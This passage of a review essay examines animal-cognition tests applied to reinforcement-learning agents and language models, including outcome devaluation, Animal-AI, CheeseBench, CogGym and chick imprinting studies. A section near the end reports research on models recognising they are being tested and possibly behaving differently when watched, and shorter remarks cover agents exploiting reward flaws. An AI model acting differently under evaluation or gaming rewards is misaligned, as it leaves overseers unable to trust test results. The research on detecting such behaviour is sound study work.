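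A rat can also fail because it doesn't yet know that the outcome has changed. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats changed their behaviour only if they had previously tasted the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which one pairing of sugar with illness had no effect on lever pressing until the rats tasted the sugar again. But Robert Rescorla found an effect without a second taste.

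Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half became ill immediately afterwards and half six hours later. The next day, the rats whose illness had been immediate performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first action. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too. A test of only the final action could therefore be misleading about the whole sequence.

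### Devaluing a reward for a fixed network

No published study appears to have used outcome devaluation or contingency degradation in Animal-AI or Psychlab. Animal-AI already has buttons that produce food, so an experimenter could build a devaluation test in four steps:

1. Train the agent with two buttons that produce different kinds of food.
2. Remove the buttons and make one kind of food costly. Continue training until the agent avoids it.
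3. Freeze the network and bring the buttons back, but have them produce nothing.
4. Record which button the agent presses first.

An agent that presses a button to get the food it expects should now prefer the button for the food that has kept its value. That button is also a control, because if the extra training has simply damaged the network, the agent should press both buttons less.

A PPO agent without memory would probably keep pressing the wrong button, because the second step retrains its reaction to the sight of the food without showing it the button. It might stop approaching the food but still press for it, like the rats that reduced only the action closest to the reward. Leibo and colleagues similarly compare most deep reinforcement learning to the slow learning that forms habits, and their agents to overtrained monkeys.

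Dreamer-v3 might not do much better, because it uses its predictions to improve its policy only during training. In a test, the trained policy chooses each action without first comparing the predicted outcomes of the alternatives.

If the agent's weights must stay fixed during the test, it has to discover the change within the episode and remember it. It might taste the spoiled food before it reaches the buttons. In contingency degradation, it would have to notice over many seconds that food arrives just as often without pressing. An agent without memory will fail both tests simply because the change can't affect its later choices. An agent with memory must also have learned to use it, so the value of the food would have to vary between training episodes. But that training could teach it the rule "after bad food, press the other button". Using a new kind of food, or spoiling it in a new way,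 would test whether the agent relies on that rule.

Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent plans. It may have a successor representation, a record of how often each situation leads to each later one. Suppose the record gives a 90% chance of food after a button press. If the food's value drops from 1 to −1, the expected value of pressing changes at once:

0.9 × 1 = 0.9 becomes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9

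The agent can therefore avoid the button without planning ahead. If the button stops working, however, the 90% stays in the record until the agent learns otherwise. This is a good reason to require both criteria. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of research on decision-making, uses a weaker standard and counts behaviour as goal-directed if it responds to either change.

### Related experiments on other agents

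The closest experiments used other simulated agents. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent that could press a lever or take leisure. The agent has a flexible policy and a simpler default policy, which gradually copies what the flexible one does most. When reward no longer depended on pressing, the agent pressed less, but it adjusted more slowly the longer it had trained, as animals do. The researchers designed the agent to explain habits, so the match supports their theory but is little evidence about agents in general.

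Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and goals in synergy*, built a simulated robot that uses the same network for habits and goals. The experimenter gives the robot an observation to aim for, and it works out what to do without changing the network, even for goals it didn't train on. But the experimenter supplies the new goal, whereas in a devaluation test the agent has to change its behaviour because an outcome has lost its value.

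*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* sets out a devaluation experiment for language-model agents but doesn't run it. One copy of the agent would train briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then make the reward worthless, or tell the agents that it was, and test them without feedback. A language model's training text probably covers habits, so the model might reproduce the expected pattern from that. The paper therefore recommends also disabling the part of the network that links the cue to the response, where researchers can identify it.

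*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests something similar in seven language models. Each model did the same writing or translation task twice, with different consequences for success, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who didn't know the consequences then compared the results. The study reports that how well the models worked didn't match the preferences they stated. The models may still have those preferences, since a model may already be doing its best in both cases or may not believe that its essay will save anyone.

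### Does a policy have a goal?

An agent may have no goal for any of these tests to find, because its policy may consist of many separate reactions with no common aim. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures that showed which keys it was already carrying. This behavior looks more like an attraction to anything resembling a key than a plan to open chests.

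Different parts of an agent can also favour different things. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the end wall, and the coin made no clear difference. But the actor ran through the wall when it could, so someone who looked only at the critic would have got the agent's goal wrong.

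Langosco and colleagues tried to test whether a goal is a good explanation of an agent's behavior at all. In a small grid world, they calculated how likely a recorded path would be if the agent were seeking some square, and how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. When an agent went to the goal's old position, the calculated probability that it was goal-seeking was 0.9999. For an agent that got stuck, it was about 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

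Brown and Young offer a partial reply to the objection. They gave each object a score and predicted an agent's choices from the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

In 89.73% of the pairs that the researchers had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Guessing would be correct in 50%. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this.

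A reflex could be just as consistent, though. A network that steers towards whatever looks most like a red cross would rank all the objects on one scale without representing any outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests language models on two-step scenarios in which a starting state leads to good or bad outcomes with known probabilities. The more capable the model, the more closely its preferences between starting states match the value of the outcomes they lead to. This is closer to having a goal than consistency alone, but the test measures what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they work for.

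Even if an agent has no single goal, researchers can find out what attracts it and under what conditions. A description such as "approaches food on open floor, but circles on large ramps" may predict Trrrrr's behaviour better than any single goal would.

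## Language models as subjects

The agents described so far learned what to do through thousands or millions of steps of trial and error. A pretrained language model starts with no practice in the arena. It has learned to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, and further training has taught it to follow instructions, so a researcher can tell it in words to fetch a green sphere. The model replies with a written command, which a program turns into movement.

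This removes the need for a training curriculum, which made the results of PPO and Dreamer-v3 hard to interpret. But the experimenter has to write instructions, which may reveal the solution, and translate between the arena and text, which may cause failures unrelated to the ability being tested. The model's connections stay fixed during the test, as in a frozen reinforcement-learning agent, but it can still learn within an episode because it can reread everything that has happened so far.

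### Three language models in Animal-AI

Most tests of what language models know about the physical world are written questions. One benchmark question is whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or a tin can. A model can answer this from what it has read, without seeing, moving or dealing with the consequences. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) therefore connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which all accept images, to Animal-AI.

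The models had three commands. "Go" moved the agent forwards or backwards by a number of units, "Turn" rotated it by a number of degrees, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan without moving. After each short script of commands, the model received one image of 512 by 512 pixels, along with its reward and health, but it received no images while the script was running. To limit costs, the researchers allowed at most 30 scripts per episode.

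The instructions gave the models a lot of information that a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover. They included the facts that transparent walls are solid and that the agent can't get back onto a blue platform, and the advice to collect yellow balls first and green ones last. A language model that leaves the green balls until last may just be following that advice.

Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks that children had played online three times. Mecattaf and colleagues compared the results with those of 59 children and the top ten entrants to the 2019 competition. The models completed some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2, which involve food in the open and choices between rewards, and occasionally succeeded in levels 5, 6 and 8. They never did better than the competition agents, and roughly matched them on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10 only because both nearly always failed. The children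 did better than the models throughout.

These results are too coarse to support fine distinctions. Each model had 12 trials per level, and a model with a 10% chance of passing each trial would still fail all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The 12 trials were also four tasks run three times each, so they provide less information than 12 different tasks would.

In a second experiment, the instructions included a worked example with images, to match the video the children had watched. The researchers used only levels 1 to 3 and found no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. With 12 trials per level, changes like these could easily be due to chance.

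### Physical understanding or steering?

Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the physical common sense that people have, but they also say that controlling the agent may have been harder than solving the problems. The second explanation seems at least as likely for many of the failures, because the models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then narrowly missed it.

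The instructions probably made this worse, because they told the models never to turn by less than 25 degrees. Suppose a piece of food as wide as the agent lies 20 units away and 12 degrees to the right. The agent has to aim within about 3 degrees to touch it. Animal-AI rounds a turn of 25 degrees down to 24, which leaves the agent pointing 12 degrees too far to the right, and it passes the food at a distance of

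20 × sin 12° ≈ 4.2 units

The model could turn twice in opposite directions, or stop halfway and aim again, but either would take extra commands. The children and the competition agents could correct their course at every step.

Receiving only one image per script also weakens the tests of hidden food. If the food rolls behind a wall while a script is running, the model may never see where it went, and then it has nothing to remember. A good control would have people play with the same commands, still images and limit of 30 scripts. If their scores dropped close to the models' scores, the interface would explain most of the gap.

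The "Think" command leaves a written record of the model's plans, which no animal can provide, but the record isn't a reliable guide to what the model does. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) tested a language model on a task in which mice have to reach a goal while avoiding a predator they often can't see. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously and staying alert, and then often went straight in with no apparent strategy.

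### Newer models in other bodies

The three models date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest recent evidence is from robotics. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models control of robot arms, legged robots and simple simulated machines. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

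Some of the tasks resemble those in Animal-AI. The model had to steer a four-legged robot to a red sphere hidden behind obstacles, get around invisible walls, or return to its starting point after all the markers had vanished. A separate trained network controlled the walking. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks of this kind. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at returning to the start but worse with the invisible walls, scoring 3% compared with 15%.

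Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and how it is controlled as on the model. When the models moved a robot arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better with help from a network trained to control the arm. This supports the suspicion that trouble with steering held back the models in Animal-AI. The results don't show how a newer model would do in Animal-AI, since neither children nor the competition agents took the robot tests.

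### Rodent experiments drawn in text

Another way to avoid the steering problem is to replace the 3D world with a grid of characters. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) does this for nine experiments from research on rats and mice, including several mazes, a chamber with levers, and a box in which the animal must cross to the other side to avoid a shock. Walls are "#" signs, and an arrow shows the agent's position and direction. The model can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay.

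The model gets the same instructions for all nine tasks. They tell it to maximise reward and offer general advice, such as repeating actions that bring reward, but don't explain the goal of any task. The model therefore has to find out what to do, as a rodent does. By default it can send eight actions at a time, see its last five exchanges, and keep a note of up to 500 characters.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for an approximate rodent reference and 38.0% for a random agent. In the radial maze, where the animal must collect food from four of eight arms and remember which it has visited, Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, while the best smaller model with downloadable weights succeeded 10% of the time. In the shock-avoidance task, however, most of the leading models succeeded only 10–40% of the time, and one of the smaller models reached 95%.

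Bugaud's scoring method favours the models. Each task came in three views (a map from above, a close-up map and a rough first-person picture), and only a model's best view counted. Opus 4.7 had ten trials per view. With that many trials, a model with a true success rate of 50% in all three views would score about 63%, because the best of three noisy results tends to be higher than the true rate. Counting only the map from above lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, possibly below the rodents.

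### The hidden platform on the map

CheeseBench's most serious flaw is in its version of the Morris water maze. In the original, a rat or mouse swims in a round pool until it finds a platform just below the surface. The animal can't see the platform, so it has to learn the platform's location from landmarks around the pool. In CheeseBench, the map marks the platform with a symbol, so a simple program that plots a route to the symbol succeeds every time.

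Bugaud acknowledges this, but still lists the hidden goal among the features that the text version preserves. The task as drawn tests whether a model can recognise a goal on a map and reach it, not whether it can remember a place. The star maze also has a visible marker where the original had a hidden goal. Deleting the symbols would provide a control. If a model was then slow on its first attempts and faster on later ones, it would be learning the location, as rodents do.

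Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, not from rodents' performance on these tasks. Many of the curves showed something other than success rates, such as how far a mouse swam or how many wrong holes it tried, so he converted them into success rates after several training sessions. He describes the figures as order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70% for shock avoidance, for example, comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that hadn't exercised reached about 53%. An eight-point lead over such a figure is not good evidence that a model does better than a rodent.

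### How much the settings matter

Bugaud also varied the settings for one smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 57% when given only its latest exchange and 27% when given the last ten. It scored 52% when it sent four actions at a time and 20% when it sent sixteen. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 47% to 32%. Depending on the settings, its score was well above or well below the random agent's 38%.

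Part of that range is noise. Three of these comparisons include a separate run with the default settings, and those runs scored 31%, 46% and 47%. A difference of 15 points between two settings may therefore mean very little, though the full range from 20% to 57% is harder to attribute to chance. Bugaud concludes that the scores measure the model together with its interface. Before claiming that a model lacks an ability, an experimenter should at least show that it still fails under the settings that suit it best.

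### Matching people and scoring well

A model can score as well as people on a test but differ from them in which questions it tends to get right. Suppose people answer three questions correctly 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and a model does so 60%, 90% and 30% of the time. Both average 60%, but the correlation between their results is 0.5. The square of the correlation, R², is 0.25. It would be 1 if the model's results rose and fell exactly in line with people's.

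In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used R² to compare 50 language models with people. Their platform, CogGym, converts published psychology experiments into a common format, so people and models get the same instructions, materials and possible answers. The first release has 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning about objects and other people. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident.

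The best models reached an R² of 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other, and corrected for the smaller groups, the values were 0.92 to 0.95. But the best model's R² for video was only 0.23 on the experiments with enough data to check how well people agree with each other.

A low match with people's answers can mean that a model made a mistake or that it followed a different but reasonable rule. In one experiment, people saw an object draped in cloth and had to say what was underneath. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time because the outline looked like one. In another, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the same unknown program would be likely to produce 41. Only 18% of the 11 people thought so,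 but three leading models said yes in every run because all the numbers are odd, which is a reasonable rule even though most people didn't follow it.

Wu and colleagues also considered whether models differ from people because the models are better at the tasks. Only 11 experiments had reported accuracy, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% right and people got 79%, which is not a significant difference. Where Gemini was more accurate relative to people, it also matched them more closely. This is evidence against that explanation, but 11 experiments are too few to settle the question for the other 247.

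R² can be perfect even when a model's ratings are wrong. If people rate four events at 80, 60, 40 and 20, a model that rates them 100, 80, 60 and 40 gets a perfect 1, and so does one that reverses the order. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of answers. For this they asked each model to estimate how a group of people would respond, so a good result shows that the model can predict people's responses, not that it responds like them. When the models answered as participants, their answers varied much less than people's, so repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for the same number of participants. Claude Opus showed only about 10% of the human variation over repeated runs.

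### Models that have read about the experiment

A language model, unlike a rat, has probably read about radial mazes. Many papers and textbooks describe the classic psychology experiments, often with the result and the correct strategy. A model could use that knowledge to pass a test of memory or learning without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models recognized experiments by showing them the materials of 175 without names or titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title of the source paper for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Neither model's responses matched people's significantly better on experiments whose titles it reproduced more closely. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 published papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was close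 to the original.

These checks would miss a model that has learned how an experiment works but can't name the paper or give its numbers. Changing the experiment's rule is a better test. One CheeseBench task shows a symbol, waits, and then rewards the subject for choosing the other symbol. An experimenter could instead reward the subject for choosing the same symbol. A model relying on the published rule should do well from the first trial in the standard version and badly at the start of the reversed one. A model that learned only from reward should start at chance in both.

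Another solution is to use new tasks. Berman and colleagues kept two classic control problems but added a new pinball game, because the classic ones appear so often in the text that models train on. In Animal-AI, an experimenter can easily create new layouts. New layouts protect against memorised solutions, but not against a model recognising the type of experiment.

### Models that recognise a test

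A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. In every model, a classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the classifiers may have detected differences in format rather than anything like a recognition of being tested.

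Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one study changed safety-related behaviour by altering models' internal sense of being tested, though the effects differed in size and direction between models. Another study added or removed models' statements that they were being tested, and found at most small effects on their answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test could distort the result in either direction, since a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

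The instructions in the experiments described here gave the models a good idea of what kind of task they were doing. CogGym's instructions tell the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment, and CheeseBench's say that it is in a behavioural experiment. Mecattaf and colleagues called their task a game. An experimenter could present the same maze as, for example, an experiment, a game and a delivery job, and compare the results.

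The description of a memory test will probably matter little if the model performs as well as it can under every description, but it matters more in a test of what the model pursues. In outcome devaluation, for example, the experimenter would need to spoil the reward in a setting that doesn't resemble the published experiments, which may be in the model's training data.

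## Where the comparison with animals fails

A test is valid if it measures what its designer meant it to measure, and a test that is valid for one kind of subject may not be for another. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of IQ tests and medical licensing exams, which are valid for people partly because people can memorise only so much. Psychologists had the same problem when they gave human tests to animals, and it arises again when an artificial agent takes a test designed for a chick or a monkey.

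### Shortcuts that no animal would use

A control condition excludes only the rival explanations that researchers thought of. In animal research, these have mostly been smells, experimenters' movements and simple learned associations. An agent in a simulation can't smell food and has no experimenter to watch, but it may respond to details too small for a person to notice, as image-recognition networks do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a network that classified an orange as a power drill after a slight change to the picture.

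Simulators can have quirks too. Suppose a food sphere hidden behind a wall still cast a faint shadow on the floor. An agent could find the food by heading for the shadow, and would pass the hidden-food tests however much the experimenter varied the delay, wall colour and hiding place.

Everything an artificial agent receives is a list of numbers, so an experimenter can check for unintended visual cues in a way that Oskar Pfungst could not with the horse Clever Hans. The experimenter puts the agent at the same spot in two arenas, with food behind the left wall in one and the right wall in the other, and compares the lists. If they are identical from the moment the food disappears, the agent must be choosing from memory rather than from anything in view, though it may be remembering some other detail that accompanied the food.

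The cognitive psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues think that their field has too easily accepted similarities between how networks and people recognise objects. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they consider the evidence for these similarities remarkably weak. They call for severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail.

Details that people can't see can still carry real information about objects. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) discusses networks that trained only on images altered to fool other networks and still did well on ordinary images, which they could not have done if the details were flukes. In a memory test, though, a reliable cue is as much of a problem as a fluke. If a shadow always marked the food, an agent could succeed by following the shadow, and its success would not show that it remembered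 where the food was.

### What chicks bring to the test

Animals come to a test with evolved senses, drives and reflexes. The cylinder task, for example, can measure self-control only in a subject with an urge to grab the food, and an artificial agent may have no such urge.

Experiments with newly hatched chicks show how much ability an animal may already have when testing begins. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with monitors on two opposite walls, so the researchers control almost everything it sees. Young chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and stay close to it. A chick's position therefore shows which object it prefers, so the researchers don't have to train it with rewards.

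*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes an experiment with eight newborn chicks. Over four days, each chick saw a virtual object go behind one of two screens thousands of times. When the screens came down, four of the chicks saw the object where it had gone in, while the other four always saw it behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. In the test, all eight spent more time near the screen the object had gone behind, at least for the first 15 to 30 seconds. The two groups did not differ, though groups of four are too small to rule out a modest difference. Even the second group favored the screen where the object had never reappeared, whereas an agent rewarded for finding the object in that world would presumably learn to wait at the other screen.

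Wood and his co-authors mainly suggest that a chick's brain is biased in what it learns. In the blog post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Steven Byrnes proposes instead that no learning is involved and that the brainstem keeps marking the place where something worth approaching was last in view. Burden and colleagues gave their "fraudster" agents a similar rule, which was to go to where the food was last visible, and these agents did not count as having object permanence. If Byrnes is right, chicks may pass this test by a method that would not count as object permanence in an agent.

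Researchers can reduce such differences by adapting the agent or the task. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes simulated zebrafish whose visual input is about as sharp as a real zebrafish's. Buckner recommends giving agents a wider range of reward signals, such as fatigue, digestion and tissue damage. Where a difference can't be removed, Firestone would adapt the task. Psychologists comparing how species learn from rewards, for example, give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because rats don't value money.

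### Raising chicks and agents in the same chamber

When an animal and an agent behave differently, the cause may be how they learn or what they have experienced. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by giving agents the same surroundings as the chicks in an experiment Wood published in 2013. They built virtual copies of the chicks' chambers in Unity, the game engine that Animal-AI also uses.

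Each chick had spent its first week with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In some test trials, this object appeared on one monitor and the other was blank. In others, one monitor showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoints that the chick was used to. Its image was therefore usually closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen, so a chick that compared only raw images would usually have gone to the wrong monitor.

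The agents learned with PPO from images of 96 by 96 pixels. Each agent's only reward came from one of three curiosity algorithms, which rewarded it for encountering images that were new to it. The researchers trained 26 agents for each algorithm in each of four conditions, 312 in all, then froze their networks and gave each one 480 test trials.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the familiar object when the other monitor was blank | 88% | 59% |
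| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

The 5% that Pak and colleagues take as proof that machines can learn the task may contain few real successes or none. They counted a chick as successful if its preference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If they used the same criterion for the agents, a few per cent of agents with no preference would have passed by chance.

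Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object. The researchers conclude that these agents recognised objects only from particular viewpoints, which is plausible because the unfamiliar object was the closer visual match. But the experiment matched what the agents and animals saw without matching their motivation. The agents had been trained with a curiosity reward for seeing new things, so some of them may have recognised the familiar object and gone to the other one.

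### Practice before the test and learning during it

The same surroundings also don't guarantee the same amount of experience. Each agent trained for a million steps, with one image per step. If a chick takes in ten images a second for twelve hours a day, it gets about three times as many in its first week:

10 × 60 × 60 × 12 × 7 ≈ 3 million

Buckner makes a similar calculation in reply to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. He thinks this could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. But too little training is probably not the main reason the agents fail. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, gave some agents ten times as many training episodes on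 a related task, and they failed in the same way as the others.

Most agents in Psychlab have had too much practice for a fair comparison with people. They train on the test, often for millions of steps. The nearest animal equivalent is a laboratory monkey that has done the same task for months. Researchers could compare these agents with a practised monkey, or with a person who has done thousands of trials, instead of someone who has just read the instructions. Testing the agents in a format they have never practised would also make the comparison fairer.

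Researchers usually freeze an agent's network after training. This matches imprinting reasonably well, because chicks stop learning about the object they imprint on after the first few days, but it is a poor match for a detour task. A dog that bumps into a transparent barrier can learn from the collision, while a frozen agent without memory responds to the same view in the same way however often it has hit the barrier. To make the comparison fairer, the experimenter can count only each subject's first attempt or let the agent keep learning during the test.

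### How many networks make a sample?

All 312 agents in Pak and colleagues' experiment had the same basic policy network, but each started with different random connections and had its own experiences in the chamber. Even among agents with the same curiosity algorithm, some sought out the familiar object, some ignored it and some avoided it. The chicks were much more alike, and the researchers suggest that this consistency may be a basic feature of biological intelligence.

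Because networks vary so much, running one of them many times is a poor substitute for training several. Suppose that a researcher trains K networks and gives each n trials. If the networks' true scores have a standard deviation of s, and single trials of one network have a standard deviation of w, the standard error of the average score is

√(s²/K + w²/(K × n))

Pak and colleagues' imprinting scores had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for each algorithm. With s = 15 and w = 40, one network tested 480 times gives a standard error of

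√(15² + 40²/480) ≈ 15 points

while ten networks tested 48 times each give

√(15²/10 + 40²/480) ≈ 5 points

The number of trials is the same, but the second estimate is three times as precise. More trials with the single network would hardly help, because they don't reduce the first term.

The number of networks a researcher needs to test depends on the claim. Many trials of one network are enough to show what that network does, which may be all an engineer who plans to use it needs to know. A claim about a learning algorithm or a training curriculum requires several training runs, but many of the results from Animal-AI come from one run per condition.

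A researcher can also copy an untrained network and give the two copies experiences that differ in only one respect. This is impossible with animals, because even identical twins don't begin life with identical brains. Chance events in training can still make the copies develop differently, so this experiment too needs several pairs, with different starting connections for each pair.

### Looking inside agents that failed

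Garimella and colleagues studied whether chicks and agents can separate an object from its background. The chicks first spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background image. In the tests, the familiar object and a new one appeared on familiar and new backgrounds. The table shows which object a subject should prefer if it follows the familiar object, and which it should prefer if it follows the familiar background.

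| Background of familiar object | Background of new object | Follows the object | Follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | New | Familiar object | Familiar object |
| New | Familiar | Familiar object | New object |
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar object | No preference |
| New | New | Familiar object | No preference |

The chicks preferred the familiar object in all four conditions. The basic agents performed at chance whenever both objects had a familiar background or both had a new one. Adding larger networks, retina-like processing that emphasises movement, or an LSTM memory did not stop the agents from depending on the background.

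Unlike Pak and colleagues' agents, these agents had been rewarded for making the familiar object fill more of their view. Nearly all of them learned to approach it, so a preference for novelty doesn't explain their failure. But the object and the background had always appeared together in training, and approaching either would have led the agent to the correct monitor. An agent might therefore have distinguished the object from the background but learned to pursue the background.

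Garimella and colleagues gave some of the agents visual networks that had already trained on large collections of images, including *Segment Anything*, which other researchers built to separate objects from their surroundings. These agents still failed. But when the researchers visualised the networks' output, they found that some attention heads (parts of a network that control which areas of an image it combines) had correctly separated the object from the background. An observer judging by behaviour alone would have concluded that these agents couldn't make the distinction. The researchers suspect that the agents failed to discover which of the available features to use.

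This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the failure, but only for the agents with pretrained visual networks. It doesn't show that the rest of the network could have used the information. An experimenter could test that by removing the background from what the visual network passes on and leaving the rest of the frozen agent unchanged. If the agent then went to the familiar object, the information was usable and the background had been drawing the agent away.

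Inspecting a network's internal representations can also reveal abilities that researchers have not tested in its behaviour. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained networks called transformers on 80,000 simulated views from a chick's chamber containing a single object. The networks learned to give similar representations to images that occurred close together in time. Among the test objects, those of the same colour had the most similar representations before training, and those of the same shape did afterwards. When the researchers limited where the simulated chick could move or look, the networks did not learn to group objects by shape.

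Real chicks recognise shapes after seeing only one object, which had been strong evidence that this ability is innate. Pandey and colleagues show that a network with no built-in knowledge of shape can learn to recognise shapes from the same views, though chicks may still be born with the ability. But these networks never had to choose between objects, and Garimella and colleagues' agents show that an agent can fail to act on useful information in its network.

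In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood, a co-author of these chick studies, argues more broadly that abilities like these can emerge when a flexible, general-purpose network learns through a body with a suitable structure. Of the studies described here, the one by Pandey and colleagues supports this idea most, but its networks learned from recorded images. The agents that had to move and choose for themselves mostly failed.

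### Performance and competence

Firestone advises interpreting such failures by distinguishing a system's competence (its underlying knowledge or capacity) from its performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps because they can't control their hands well, but they look longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface.

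He recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** In one study, researchers passed images through a model of the human retina before a network saw them. Alterations that fooled networks under these conditions also tended to fool people who saw the images briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
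- **Adapt the task to each subject.** People's ability to recognise an image from a small piece of it collapses when the piece shrinks below a certain size, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers had selected the pieces for people. With pieces selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Firestone names the Animal-AI Olympics and warns that differences in success will be hard to interpret unless researchers consider such constraints. The later results support him. Children's scores were associated with their experience of video games, and language models missed food partly because they were instructed not to make small turns. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give another example in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. Language models often fail to add large numbers because they receive text in chunks that can split a number awkwardly,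 and they do much better when researchers reduce that problem.

The distinction would be useless if people could use it to excuse every failure, so anyone who blames a constraint should name it and test what happens without it. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, which might explain why they don't learn to speak. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself. Firestone thinks one failure of neural networks may be similar. Nine image-recognition networks could learn whether two shapes were touching, but remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find both tasks easy, and neither blurred vision nor a limited choice of answers can explain the difference.

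### Bias in judging machines

Buckner is concerned more with the standard people hold machines to than with the constraints on machines. He has criticised comparisons in which children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. He argues that researchers overlooked this difference because they assumed human intelligence didn't depend on such support.

Buckner sees the same bias when critics say that agents exploit flaws in a reward instead of learning the real task. People also exploit such flaws. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. Buckner says that the game was badly designed and needed repair, and nobody concludes that the players were incapable of learning.

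Buckner's argument is a good reason not to call an agent stupid for using a shortcut. But if an agent finds food by following a shadow, its score is still no evidence about its memory, even if a clever person would have done the same. Buckner claims only to rebut several popular arguments that neural networks don't think like people, not to show that they do.

### Borrowed words and new ones

Psychological vocabulary can also make a comparison misleading. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) have few objections to words like "memory" and "learning", which already have technical meanings in computing or are very broad. They are more worried about "agency", "perception", "imagination" and "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others. Scientists still disagree about which animals have some of these abilities. Such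 terms can also have moral implications, because a reader may assume that an agent with "motivations" has desires or responsibilities.

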